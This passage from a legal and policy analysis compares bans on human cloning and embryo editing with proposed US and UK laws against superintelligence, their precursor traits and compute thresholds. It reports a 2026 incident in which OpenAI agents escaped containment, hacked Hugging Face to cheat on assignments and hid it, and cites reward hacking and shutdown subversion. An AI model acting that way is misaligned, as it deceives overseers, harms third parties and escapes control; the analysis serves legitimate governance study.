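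The team split the work between two countries, as British MPs in 2001 had feared a cloner might. The easiest way to stop them would have been to enforce an export rule in New York before the embryo left. Mexican law may also have forbidden Zhang's experiment. The regulation that led Baylis and colleagues to count Mexico among the countries with a ban allows research on assisted fertilisation only in cases of sterility, and the boy's mother could conceive. If the regulation did apply, it failed because nobody enforced it.

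### Companies that want to edit embryos

For several years after He Jiankui's arrest, hardly anyone openly sought to make another edited child. Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples in Russia, but the health ministry called the idea premature and he did not go ahead. In 2025, new companies with private investors and a long-term plan entered the field.

Preventive, a company in San Francisco run by the scientist Lucas Harrington, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had looked at places where such work might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Harrington said the company would not try to start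 a pregnancy until research had shown the technique to be safe.

Manhattan Genomics also appeared in 2025, founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie and the geneticist Eriona Hysolli. They planned to start with animals and focus on serious diseases caused by a single gene. By September 2026 Tie was running Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its gene repair technology in cells. According to Stein, the company hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

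None of these companies has announced a pregnancy. The research they describe is legal in much of the United States as long as nobody transfers an edited embryo, so they can spend years improving the technique without testing a ban.

Academic laboratories are also improving embryo editing. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported using base editing on human zygotes, embryos at the single-cell stage. A base editor changes one letter of DNA into another without cutting both strands. Egli's group had earlier found that the cuts made by ordinary CRISPR could cause an embryo to lose part or all of a chromosome. In the new study, the team edited two places in the genome to see whether base editing could avoid such damage, and did not start any pregnancies (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Nucleus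 Genomics, a company that screens embryos for genetic disorders, supported the work. Kathy Niakan's laboratory in Cambridge is also using base editing (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*).

Alexis Komor, a chemist who helped to invent base editing, said that Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" and called the study a gateway to enhancement. If such an agreement existed, it did not stop Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team from editing human embryos in Oregon in 2017, or Egli's own group from doing so before 2026. Congress has not forbidden this research, and Komor's comment suggests that restraint in America depends on scientists relying on each other's sense of what is acceptable.

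#### The call for a ten-year moratorium

On 27 May 2025, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine tried to strengthen that restraint by calling for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The call followed a conference of scientists, bioethicists and others in Washington that March (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). ISCT (2025) summarised their reasons as a lack of evidence of safety, few uses for heritable editing as other therapies improve, and no global ethical consensus.

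The statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* pointed out, but it was meant to guide national legislatures. The three organisations repeated it in November 2025, after the news about Preventive. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they rejected the claim that editing should proceed because the technology is ready and called for "enforceable global governance".

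Their members include companies that treat patients by editing body cells. Those companies would suffer if a badly edited baby led governments to restrict gene therapy in general, and embryo editing could one day reduce the number of patients they treat. These interests are a reason to check their arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong. The safety argument is strong, since nobody has yet shown that an edited embryo reliably becomes a healthy person.

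Their argument about need is more open to dispute. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, listed "lack of medical need" first among their reasons for waiting at least ten years. However, KSL reported that gene-editing treatments are now saving people with severe genetic diseases, who can still pass the mutations on to their children. As more of these patients grow up and start families, more couples may want to remove the mutation. Most could still avoid having an affected child by testing embryos, which limits the added demand.

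### Why there are so few known cases

By December 2026, there were no confirmed cloned children and three known edited children, all from He Jiankui's experiment. These totals exclude children born after mitochondrial replacement. The count is less reliable for editing than for cloning, because an edited child looks like any other, while a clone would eventually look like the person copied. He Jiankui's case became public partly because he wanted it to, but a doctor who edited one embryo for a discreet couple might never be found out.

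Professional norms, technical failure, weak demand and good substitutes could each explain much of this record, so it is unclear how much the law contributed.

#### Technical failure

Low success rates explain the absence of human clones better than any other single cause. The scientists who made Dolly started with 277 reconstructed eggs, obtained 29 embryos fit to transfer, put them into 13 ewes, and got one lamb. Primates proved harder to clone, and it was January 2018 before scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method.

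| Source of the nuclei | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foetal monkey cells | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2, both healthy |
| Adult monkey cells | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2, both died soon after birth |

The result for adult cells matters most for reproductive cloning, since the usual aim is to copy someone already living. Forty-two surrogates produced no surviving infant. A cloner who faced similar odds would need dozens of women, many donated eggs, and a willingness to cause repeated miscarriages and deaths. Such a project would be hard to keep secret, and few doctors would join it. Zavos' eleven embryos would have given him about a one-in-four chance of a single birth at the rate for foetal cells, and about a one-in-nine chance at the rate for adult cells.

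This barrier may not last. In 2024 Chinese scientists reported a healthy cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta, and had transferred only 11 embryos to seven surrogates. One survivor is too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that a faulty placenta causes many of the failures.

Technical failure explains much less about editing. He Jiankui's team got its first pregnancy within six attempts, which is not far from the success rate of ordinary fertility treatment. The difficulty is that the child may be born with the wrong change, which does not stop a reckless person from trying. Chinese scientists first reported editing human embryos in 2015, and the twins from He's experiment were born three years later.

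#### Law and professional norms

The law clearly stopped some plans. Antinori could not set up in Britain after December 2001, and Zavos said he had worked abroad. He Jiankui, the only scientist known to have made edited children, worked in China, where no statute made it a crime. That fits the view that criminal law deters, but it is a single case. He Jiankui also ignored rules, forged an approval and hid the experiment, so it is far from certain that the threat of prison would have stopped him.

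The American record is evidence that laws are not the main reason clinics haven't cloned humans. Congress never made reproductive cloning a crime, and most states have no law against it, yet no American clinic has produced a human clone. The FDA's claim to jurisdiction may have discouraged some people, but low success rates and the views of other doctors probably mattered more.

Norms can change, and the institutions that enforce them can disappear. In 2015 the organisers of the first international summit on gene editing said that heritable editing should not go ahead until there was a consensus for it. Two years later, as Zou and colleagues recount, the American academies suggested that it could be allowed in future for certain serious diseases, and did not call for a moratorium. In 1985 a US federal committee declared that it would "not at present entertain proposals for germ line alteration".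 *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that the government disbanded the committee in 2019 and that no public body now does the same work. Norms also depend on colleagues to object, but the foreign scientists who knew of He's plans did not report him.

#### Demand and substitutes

Few people want a clone. Doctors can usually help an infertile man have a genetic child by injecting a single sperm into an egg, and a couple who cannot use their own eggs or sperm can use a donor's. A parent who hopes to replace a dead child would get a baby who shares the child's genes but would live a different life. Cloning also lost much of its scientific appeal once researchers could make stem cells without embryos.

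Editing has a clearer medical use, but embryo testing serves nearly all the same couples at lower risk. The couples in He's experiment could not get ordinary fertility treatment in China, but even they had a safer alternative in principle, because doctors can wash sperm to prevent HIV infection.

Mitochondrial replacement suggests that a national ban mostly moves a technique elsewhere once it works and people want it. Demand is strong because embryo testing does not work for some women with faulty mitochondria, whose eggs all carry too many. The technique also works well enough for ordinary clinics to offer it. Patients and doctors soon found a way around the American restrictions, and clinics in several countries now sell it. The comparison with editing is imperfect, because many scientists who oppose editing accept mitochondrial replacement, so the norm against it is also weaker.

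#### Why the record cannot settle the question

These causes are hard to separate because they have almost always been present together. Where cloning is a crime, it is also unsafe, disreputable and of little use. To measure the effect of the law alone, a researcher would need to compare violations in places that differ only in their law, but there has been only one confirmed violator.

The causes also affect each other. A ban discourages investors and clinics, so fewer people practise the technique and its success rate stays low. Doctors may refuse to take part because the technique is illegal, and legislators may ban it because doctors disapprove. Without a ban, the norm against the technique might have weakened as it improved, but nobody can test this.

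The new companies have money and skilled staff, and they intend to make editing accurate enough for patients. If they succeed, technical failure will no longer protect the bans, and scientists who object only on safety grounds will have less reason to object. Much will then depend on whether the companies wait for Congress to remove the budget clause or take their embryos to a country without a ban, and on how many couples choose editing over embryo testing.

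A company that has not yet shown its technique to be safe would hold back even without a law, so its restraint now is not evidence that the law works. There will be evidence if a company announces that it is ready and still cannot get permission.

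## Defining a prohibited AI system by what it can do

The bans on cloning and heritable genome editing apply when somebody performs a specified act with an embryo, whereas the bills against superintelligence apply when a computer system has certain abilities, even if nobody has used them. The drafters of the bills had to choose which abilities to name and how strong each must be before building the system becomes a crime.

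### The American bill

Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued with the first announcement, defines superintelligence by two tests, and a system that meets either would be banned. The first test covers AI whose mental abilities "match or exceed" those of people over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

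News reports on the full bill worded the first test differently. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that a system must exceed human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) used the same verb. The difference is large because a ban on systems that "match" people would also cover artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning.

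Without the phrase about easy modification, a developer could train a superintelligent model, suppress one ability and claim that the model was no longer covered. This problem is peculiar to software. But the summary does not specify who must find the modification easy, and a change that a leading laboratory could make in an afternoon might be impossible for anyone else.

The second test's reference to undermining a government is looser. A propaganda campaign could do that without disempowering humanity. The natural reading is that undermining a government counts only as a means of disempowering everyone, but a prosecutor could argue that Congress mentioned it because lawmakers thought it was bad enough on its own.

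#### The precursor characteristics

The bill also bans systems that are not superintelligent but have a trait that might lead there. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026, quotes the test. A "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six:

- the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development
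- the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions
- probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders named in September as one of the dangerous abilities the ban would cover

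Almost any advance in AI, including better memory or cheaper training, "could lead to" superintelligence, so the list of six abilities has to define what is banned. If a court treated the list as complete, developers would at least know which abilities to test for. If it treated the six as examples, developers could not tell whether an improvement in ordinary reasoning was a crime.

The listed traits are also broad. Nearly every chatbot can deceive someone, since it can bluff in a card game or play a liar in a story. A chemistry textbook gives some help to someone designing a chemical weapon, and whether an AI system gives more depends on how much that person already knows. A software agent that edits its own stored instructions modifies its own functions in a small way. A court would probably require something more serious in each case, but a judge would have to set the threshold.

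#### Who commits the offence

Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one precursor trait. Deployment includes internal use. AI companies run their strongest models internally before releasing them, and a ban on public release alone would not cover that use.

The word "possess" extends the offence well beyond the laboratories. Anyone can download the weights of some powerful models and keep a copy, so a hospital or a student could possess a banned system. "Fund" covers investors. A developer that discovers a prohibited trait during testing already possesses the banned system. According to the sponsors' summary, the new federal agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so the sponsors evidently expect some developers to come forward and have a model repaired. Unless the law protects developers who report such traits, they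 have a reason not to test for them.

The bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which Schlangen considers a fault. But a ban limited to intentional violations could hardly work, because a model acquires its abilities in training and a company could nearly always say truthfully that it had not intended its model to learn to hack. A student who had no idea what a downloaded model could do would still have a defence under a recklessness standard.

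Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Both penalties also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the ban.

Alongside the ban, the bill would pause development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it publicly. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems team. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

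S. 5493 has not become law. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The British bill

The British bill, published in draft as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain public authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). It has no test of intelligence. Pinsent Masons quotes almost identical words from the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September. ControlAI wrote its draft with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

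This largely avoids what the technology minister Kanishka Narayan called the "considerable debate and uncertainty" around superintelligence, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A British court would have to decide whether a system could defeat the state, which is much closer to the harm the bill's supporters fear, and would not have to define human-level intelligence.

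The definition has some odd consequences. Parliament and the courts are not on the list of authorities, so a system able to corrupt every judge in the country would qualify only if it could also get round the government, the armed forces or the police. The definition also does not require the system to act on its own, so an adaptive hacking program that a hostile state could use to disable police communications might count as superintelligence, even though it is good at only one thing. When Sobel spoke for the bill, he described an entity capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", but the definition includes none of those abilities.

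Sobel has proposed another definition in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes, would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system must be able to do all three, and the word "autonomously" would exclude a hacking tool that people direct. If Parliament passed both texts unchanged, the same system could be superintelligent under one Act but not the other.

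#### Resources, skills and accelerants

The draft regulates three kinds of precursor. A precursor resource is a measurable input, such as computing capacity, and its suppliers must keep records of their customers. A precursor skill is an ability whose growth indicates that superintelligence is getting closer. A precursor accelerant is a research objective that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible.

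Ministers must specify four skills in regulations, and can add others with Parliament's approval. The four skills are attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology. In each case the system must be able to act "independently". Under the draft, a system still counts as acting independently if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if people merely supply resources or carry out the system's directions, so a company could not avoid the rule by having an employee click a button.

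The skills are wider than their names suggest. High-risk technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", so an AI that could design a car by itself would probably have that skill. The money skill covers "revenue-generating activity" that can pay for things like staff and servers, so an agent that runs an online shop well enough to pay for them might have it.

This breadth is serious because the draft ties precursor skills to the main offence. It makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system "or facilitate" its development, and facilitation includes activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Suppose a British security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, so that they can repair the weaknesses. The model would be equally able to break into networks without consent,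 so the company would be improving the model's capability for cyberattack. Under the draft, the intended benefits would be no defence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

A developer can also commit the offence through "reckless disregard" of the risk. Section 8 presumes that a substantial risk existed if the developer's activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. The prosecutor must still show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. This is wider than ordinary recklessness because a developer who never thought about the danger can be guilty. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, failing to take the precautions that ministers prescribe is enough to prove reckless disregard, provided the failure happened at the time and is materially connected with the risk.

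A separate offence covers accelerants and also carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Ministers must list automated AI research as an accelerant. Companies that commit these offences face a fine of up to £18 million or a tenth of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must order the destruction of forfeited models unless investigators need them. Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system is an offence, but possessing one is not.

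The draft handles accidental discoveries better than the American summary does. Ministers would have six months to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not stop a developer from disclosing an unintended result. The scheme would protect only people who had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. Ministers could also issue an emergency direction to stop work for up to six months, even if nobody had broken the law.

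Two drafting weaknesses would matter in court. First, no ability is a precursor skill until ministers specify it in regulations. The draft says that they "must" do so but sets no deadline, so a reluctant minister could leave the list empty for some time. Second, the penalty for failing to take precautions refers to section 13(7), which contains the minister's duty to review his own risk assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. A judge might correct an obvious mistake, but a criminal defendant is entitled to argue the point.

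Private members' bills rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons notes, and the government has declined to support this one. It would apply only to activities carried out in substantial part in the United Kingdom, so work done wholly abroad would not be an offence.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

The American definition of 2026 resembles one that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, that bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can operate autonomously for long periods, can match or exceed human cognition "across most domains", and could potentially modify itself to circumvent human control.

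This definition covers only systems that have all three abilities, so it is much narrower than Sanders and Casar's. It would exclude a model that outperforms people at most intellectual work but cannot alter itself. "Most domains" is also stricter than "a broad range", because a range can be broad without including most domains.

Rather than ban superintelligence, the 2025 bill would set up a federal testing programme for advanced systems, which it identifies mainly by the computing used in training, according to Congress Docket. The programme would help Congress judge whether such systems could reach superintelligence, and would propose ways to prevent or manage that, including "potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. An imprecise definition does little damage there, because testers would use it to decide what to look for and no one would go to prison under it.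 The Senate has not debated the bill on the floor.

The table sorts the definitions by what they name. A "trait" means an ability that the law restricts because of what it may lead to.

| Definition | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, first test | Matching or exceeding people over a broad range of tasks | Ability |
| Sanders–Casar, second test | Being able to disempower humanity | Ability, described by its result |
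| Sanders–Casar, precursors | Any one of six characteristics | Trait |
| British bill, superintelligence | Being able to damage national security by overcoming the authorities | Ability, described by its result |
| British bill, skills | Four abilities, plus any that ministers add | Trait |
| British bill, accelerants | Research aimed at letting AI do AI research largely by itself | Purpose |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Autonomy, human-level cognition and possible self-modification, all together | Ability |

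### Whether current models already qualify

An incident that became public in July 2026 is a useful test of these texts. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and, according to Axios, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating. Sanders' office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

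These agents had two of the precursor traits in the American bill, since they hacked into computers and deceived the people supervising them. They also had a skill covered by the British bill, attacking computer systems, and used it without human direction. But they were probably not superintelligent under the British definition, because getting past OpenAI's safeguards and another company's security falls far short of defeating the police or the army. The British bill would therefore treat the incident as a serious warning and regulate the skill, while the American bill would ban the system.

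#### "Match or exceed"

The first American test is harder to apply, because a model's abilities are uneven. The best models of 2026 are better than nearly everyone at mathematics and much programming, yet they make mistakes on visual questions that most people find easy. Their abilities also vary within a single profession. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code that serves models to users.

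Whether such a system matches human performance depends first on which humans the law uses as the standard. Compared with an ordinary adult, current models already do as well or better at translating, summarising, programming, answering medical questions and solving equations. That is a broad range of tasks on any normal reading, and the definition does not require the system to be good at everything. Whether they match an expert in each field is much less certain. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, which is less than would be expected of a professional.

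*Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a Resistbot petition for the bill, quotes OpenAI's president as saying that "we are in the AGI era". A prosecutor would like to use that statement, but a company's enthusiasm for its product is poor evidence of what a statute means.

A defendant has a better argument from the bill's structure. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently but pause the development of advanced AI only until the new department has written its rules. If the advanced systems of 2026 were already superintelligent, little development could resume after the pause. A court that read the bill as a whole would probably conclude that superintelligence means something beyond the models its sponsors knew about, and it could reach that result by comparing systems' abilities with those of experts. Congress would do better to write that comparison into the definition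 than to leave the choice to a jury.

#### "Automate or greatly accelerate"

Schlangen's main objection concerns the first precursor trait. He notes that the sponsors' press release said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". He argues that whether the models "greatly" accelerate research is debatable, but that "automate" carries no such qualifier. If the sponsors' description is accurate, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories already have.

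The press release does not settle the matter, because a judge has to apply the words of the statute and a politician may describe a model loosely at a launch. "Automate" could mean automating any part of the research, in which case the trait would cover simple programs that try out different training settings overnight, which researchers used long before large language models. It could also mean automating the whole process, which no company has announced. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Despite that increase, people still led about three-quarters of the work.

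"Greatly accelerate" is more likely to cover current systems. Schlangen cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published an estimate on 5 November that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of that doubling to the use of AI in research and development, which would mean that AI had raised the rate of improvement by over 50 per cent. Progress on well-specified tasks is not the same as progress in research generally, but a jury could easily regard such a gain as great, and the next generation of models will probably make the point harder to dispute. Schlangen seems to be right that the trait covers present systems, though "greatly accelerate", the clause he thinks debatable, supports his case better.

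### Whether the sponsors intended this

A supporter of the bill can reply that it is meant to cover present systems. Casar said in September that in four years the industry had gone from the first ChatGPT to "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. Sanders cited OpenAI's escaped agents as a reason to act now. On this view, it is not a flaw in the bill that the models behind those events would be illegal.

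This is a good answer to the charge that the drafters made a mistake, but it does not fit everything else the sponsors have said. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". General-purpose models that might help with medical research can often speed up AI research too, because both consist largely of reading papers, writing code and analysing results. Removing a model's ability to do AI research without making it worse at programming and statistics would be much harder than removing its knowledge of a particular virus, which may leave the rest of the model useful.

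The reply also justifies a ban on building such systems better than a ban on possessing them. If the prohibited trait covers models already in wide use, a possession ban would make everyone who holds a copy a potential defendant on the day it takes effect. Sponsors who want to stop a few laboratories could instead prohibit development and large-scale deployment, and give everyone else time to hand over or delete their copies.

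Other supporters accept that the terms are contested but say regulators can interpret them. The Resistbot petition attributes this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert judgement. He adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late.

Yampolskiy's argument works well for the new department but less well for a crime with a 20-year sentence. An official who reviews a plan before development can ask for more tests, explain her concerns and change her mind. A criminal defendant needs to know the boundary before crossing it, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to give fair warning. Congress could combine review with criminal penalties by making it a crime to build a system the department has classified as dangerous, or to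 build one without submitting it for review. The experts would then interpret "greatly accelerate" in advance, and the jury would decide only whether the developer had obeyed. A developer could still try to mislead the department about what its system could do, so the law would also need a penalty for false information, like the one in the British draft.

### Waiting for the catastrophe

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez has raised a more basic objection, that a ban defined by catastrophe cannot be enforced in time. If the law prohibits whatever disempowers humanity, only the disaster would prove conclusively that a system qualifies, and by then there may be no courts. Before the disaster, a prosecutor has only a prediction, and the developer can find an expert who predicts otherwise. A useful ban therefore has to be defined by something that people can observe earlier.

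One objection is that a law can prohibit the ability to cause a catastrophe, so nobody has to wait for one to happen. Both bills do this. The British definition covers a system that "can cause" serious damage, and the second American test refers to "sufficient capabilities". Courts regularly assess dangerous abilities. For example, a prosecutor doesn't have to set off a bomb to prove that it would have destroyed a building.

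But engineers have exploded many similar bombs, and no one has watched an AI system overthrow a government. A laboratory can't test for this directly either. It can test whether a model breaks into a simulated network, persuades volunteers or earns money, and an expert must then infer whether these abilities together would defeat a state. Experts who agree about every test result may still disagree about that inference. The trial would largely be about the component abilities, which the legislature could have named in the first place, so Hernandez's argument would still have force.

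A better objection is that a law can punish people for taking the risk. Under the British draft, a developer commits the offence of reckless disregard if his activities carried a substantial risk of producing a superintelligent system and he ignored that risk or unreasonably accepted it, even if no such system exists. In principle, police could intervene halfway through a training run. But the draft makes this practicable mainly by presuming a risk when a precursor skill improves. Without that presumption, the prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that an unprecedented disaster had been substantially likely.

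A list of early signs has a drawback too, because it will omit some dangers. A system might gain power by a route that no drafter thought of, such as making itself so useful that officials stop overruling it. A developer could also stop training just short of a listed ability. A general clause about catastrophe covers those cases, and courts can use it to determine the list's purpose. Hernandez's argument is persuasive against a catastrophe clause that stands alone, but it is much weaker against one that backs up a list, as in both bills.

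### A ban on self-improvement alone

On the podcast *Machine Gods* in November 2026, Casar proposed a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The ban would last until people had better control of the situation. He said the bill would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republican support.

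Representative Ro Khanna had already announced a similar plan. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported in September that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of a broader plan to regulate the industry.

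A narrower ban would avoid many of the difficulties with the six traits. It would not criminalize owning a chatbot that can bluff, and it would target the process that could make AI improve faster than anyone can supervise. But people could still reach superintelligence in other ways, such as by designing each new model themselves and training it with more computing power.

The ban would still need a definition of "recursive self-improvement". When asked on the podcast how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. Schlangen notes that the term appears only once in that bill and is not defined. The bill's closest equivalent to a definition is the precursor trait about accelerating research, which probably covers systems in use today. If Casar copied that wording into the new bill, he would reintroduce the problem he was trying to avoid.

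ControlAI's draft definition of automated AI research is a more exact model. It covers the objective of enabling AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". Because the rule is about how people organise the work, an inspector could check it by asking who approved each stage and when, without measuring how intelligent the system is.

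The two approaches give different answers about current practice. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August under human supervision. If people approved the plans before every important stage, the British definition would not cover that work, however much it sped up research. Under the American trait it would probably be illegal, because the trait depends on what the system can do, whether or not people supervise it.

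The British draft disregards nominal or perfunctory human involvement when it defines a precursor skill, but not when it defines automated research. A company could therefore appoint someone to approve every plan a model proposed, perhaps hundreds a day, and claim that a person had approved each stage in advance. Drafters could fix this by requiring the reviewer to understand the plan and have the power to reject it. Companies would dislike this requirement because real review would slow their research, though the bill's supporters would presumably welcome the delay.

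The definition also depends on the developer's objective, which would be easy to prove for some companies. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if it pursued that aim in Britain, a prosecutor would need little other evidence of its objective. A more cautious company could say that it was only building a better programming assistant. If its engineers used the assistant to design the next model, the prosecutor would have to show from internal plans, budgets and messages when the company had moved from building a programming tool to automating AI research.

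## Using computing power and test results as stand-ins for capability

A court applying either of the 2026 bills would have to judge what an AI system can do, which its own developers often learn only after building it. Legislators can avoid part of this difficulty by regulating a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what the rule is meant to control. A speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. A law that required only safe driving would leave every motorist and police officer to decide what that means, whereas a limit of 55 miles per hour sets one standard for all of them. But the limit is sometimes wrong, because some people drive safely above it and others drive dangerously below it.

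The two main proxies for dangerous ability in AI are the amount of computation a developer uses in training and the model's test results. A developer can work out the amount of computation before training starts. Test results are better evidence of the danger, but they come later and are easier to dispute.

### How a proxy drifts from its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research organisation the Institute for Law and AI, describes how laws that rely on stand-ins can fail. It takes the idea from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing game, but they rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting other boats and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished the race. A law fails in a similar way when people can comply with its wording while defeating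 its purpose, or when it burdens people who pose no danger. This can happen because the drafters were careless or because the technology changed later, as it did when cloning made it possible to create an embryo without fertilisation, which British law had used to define the term.

One of the institute's cases is especially close to AI. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to keep hostile countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed it, and American companies could not freely sell machines that foreign competitors were also making. The government raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000,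 more than 400 times the 1991 figure.

By then the limit had a worse problem, because engineers had learned to link many cheap computers into a cluster that could outperform most supercomputers, and each machine was slow enough to export freely. Changing the limit could not fix this, since the speed of one machine no longer determined what a buyer could do. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006, and by the institute's count, the controls bore no real relation to their purpose for almost seven years. A power to update a threshold therefore helps when the number has become too low or too high, but not when the threshold is based on the wrong measure.

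The institute advises legislators to avoid proxies where a direct rule would work. Where they do use a proxy, they should state the rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and let regulators change the proxy quickly. Regulators can make such changes quickly. After Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to fit just within American export limits, the Commerce Department announced a new rule in October 2023 that took effect in less than a week, although the original controls were already a year old.

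A statement of purpose can guide a regulator or a civil court, but it is less useful in a criminal ban. A judge who reads criminal law strictly will hesitate to convict a developer who stayed below the numerical threshold, whatever purpose the preamble gives. The institute concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such statements work.

### The thresholds in force and proposed

Laws that use computation as a proxy usually count the arithmetic operations performed in training. These counts are large enough that people write them as powers of ten (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros). As developers increase computation along with a model's size and data, its prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way, and its practical abilities usually improve too, but less predictably. The institute's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early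 OpenAI language model. Smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10²² operations.

Computation is a practical measure for a regulator because developers have to budget for it in advance, and an inspector can check the total afterwards from the number of chips and how long they ran. A high threshold also exempts students and small companies, who can't afford large training runs.

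The lowest thresholds come from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

| Rule | Status | Training operations | What happens above the threshold |
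|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents; those with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
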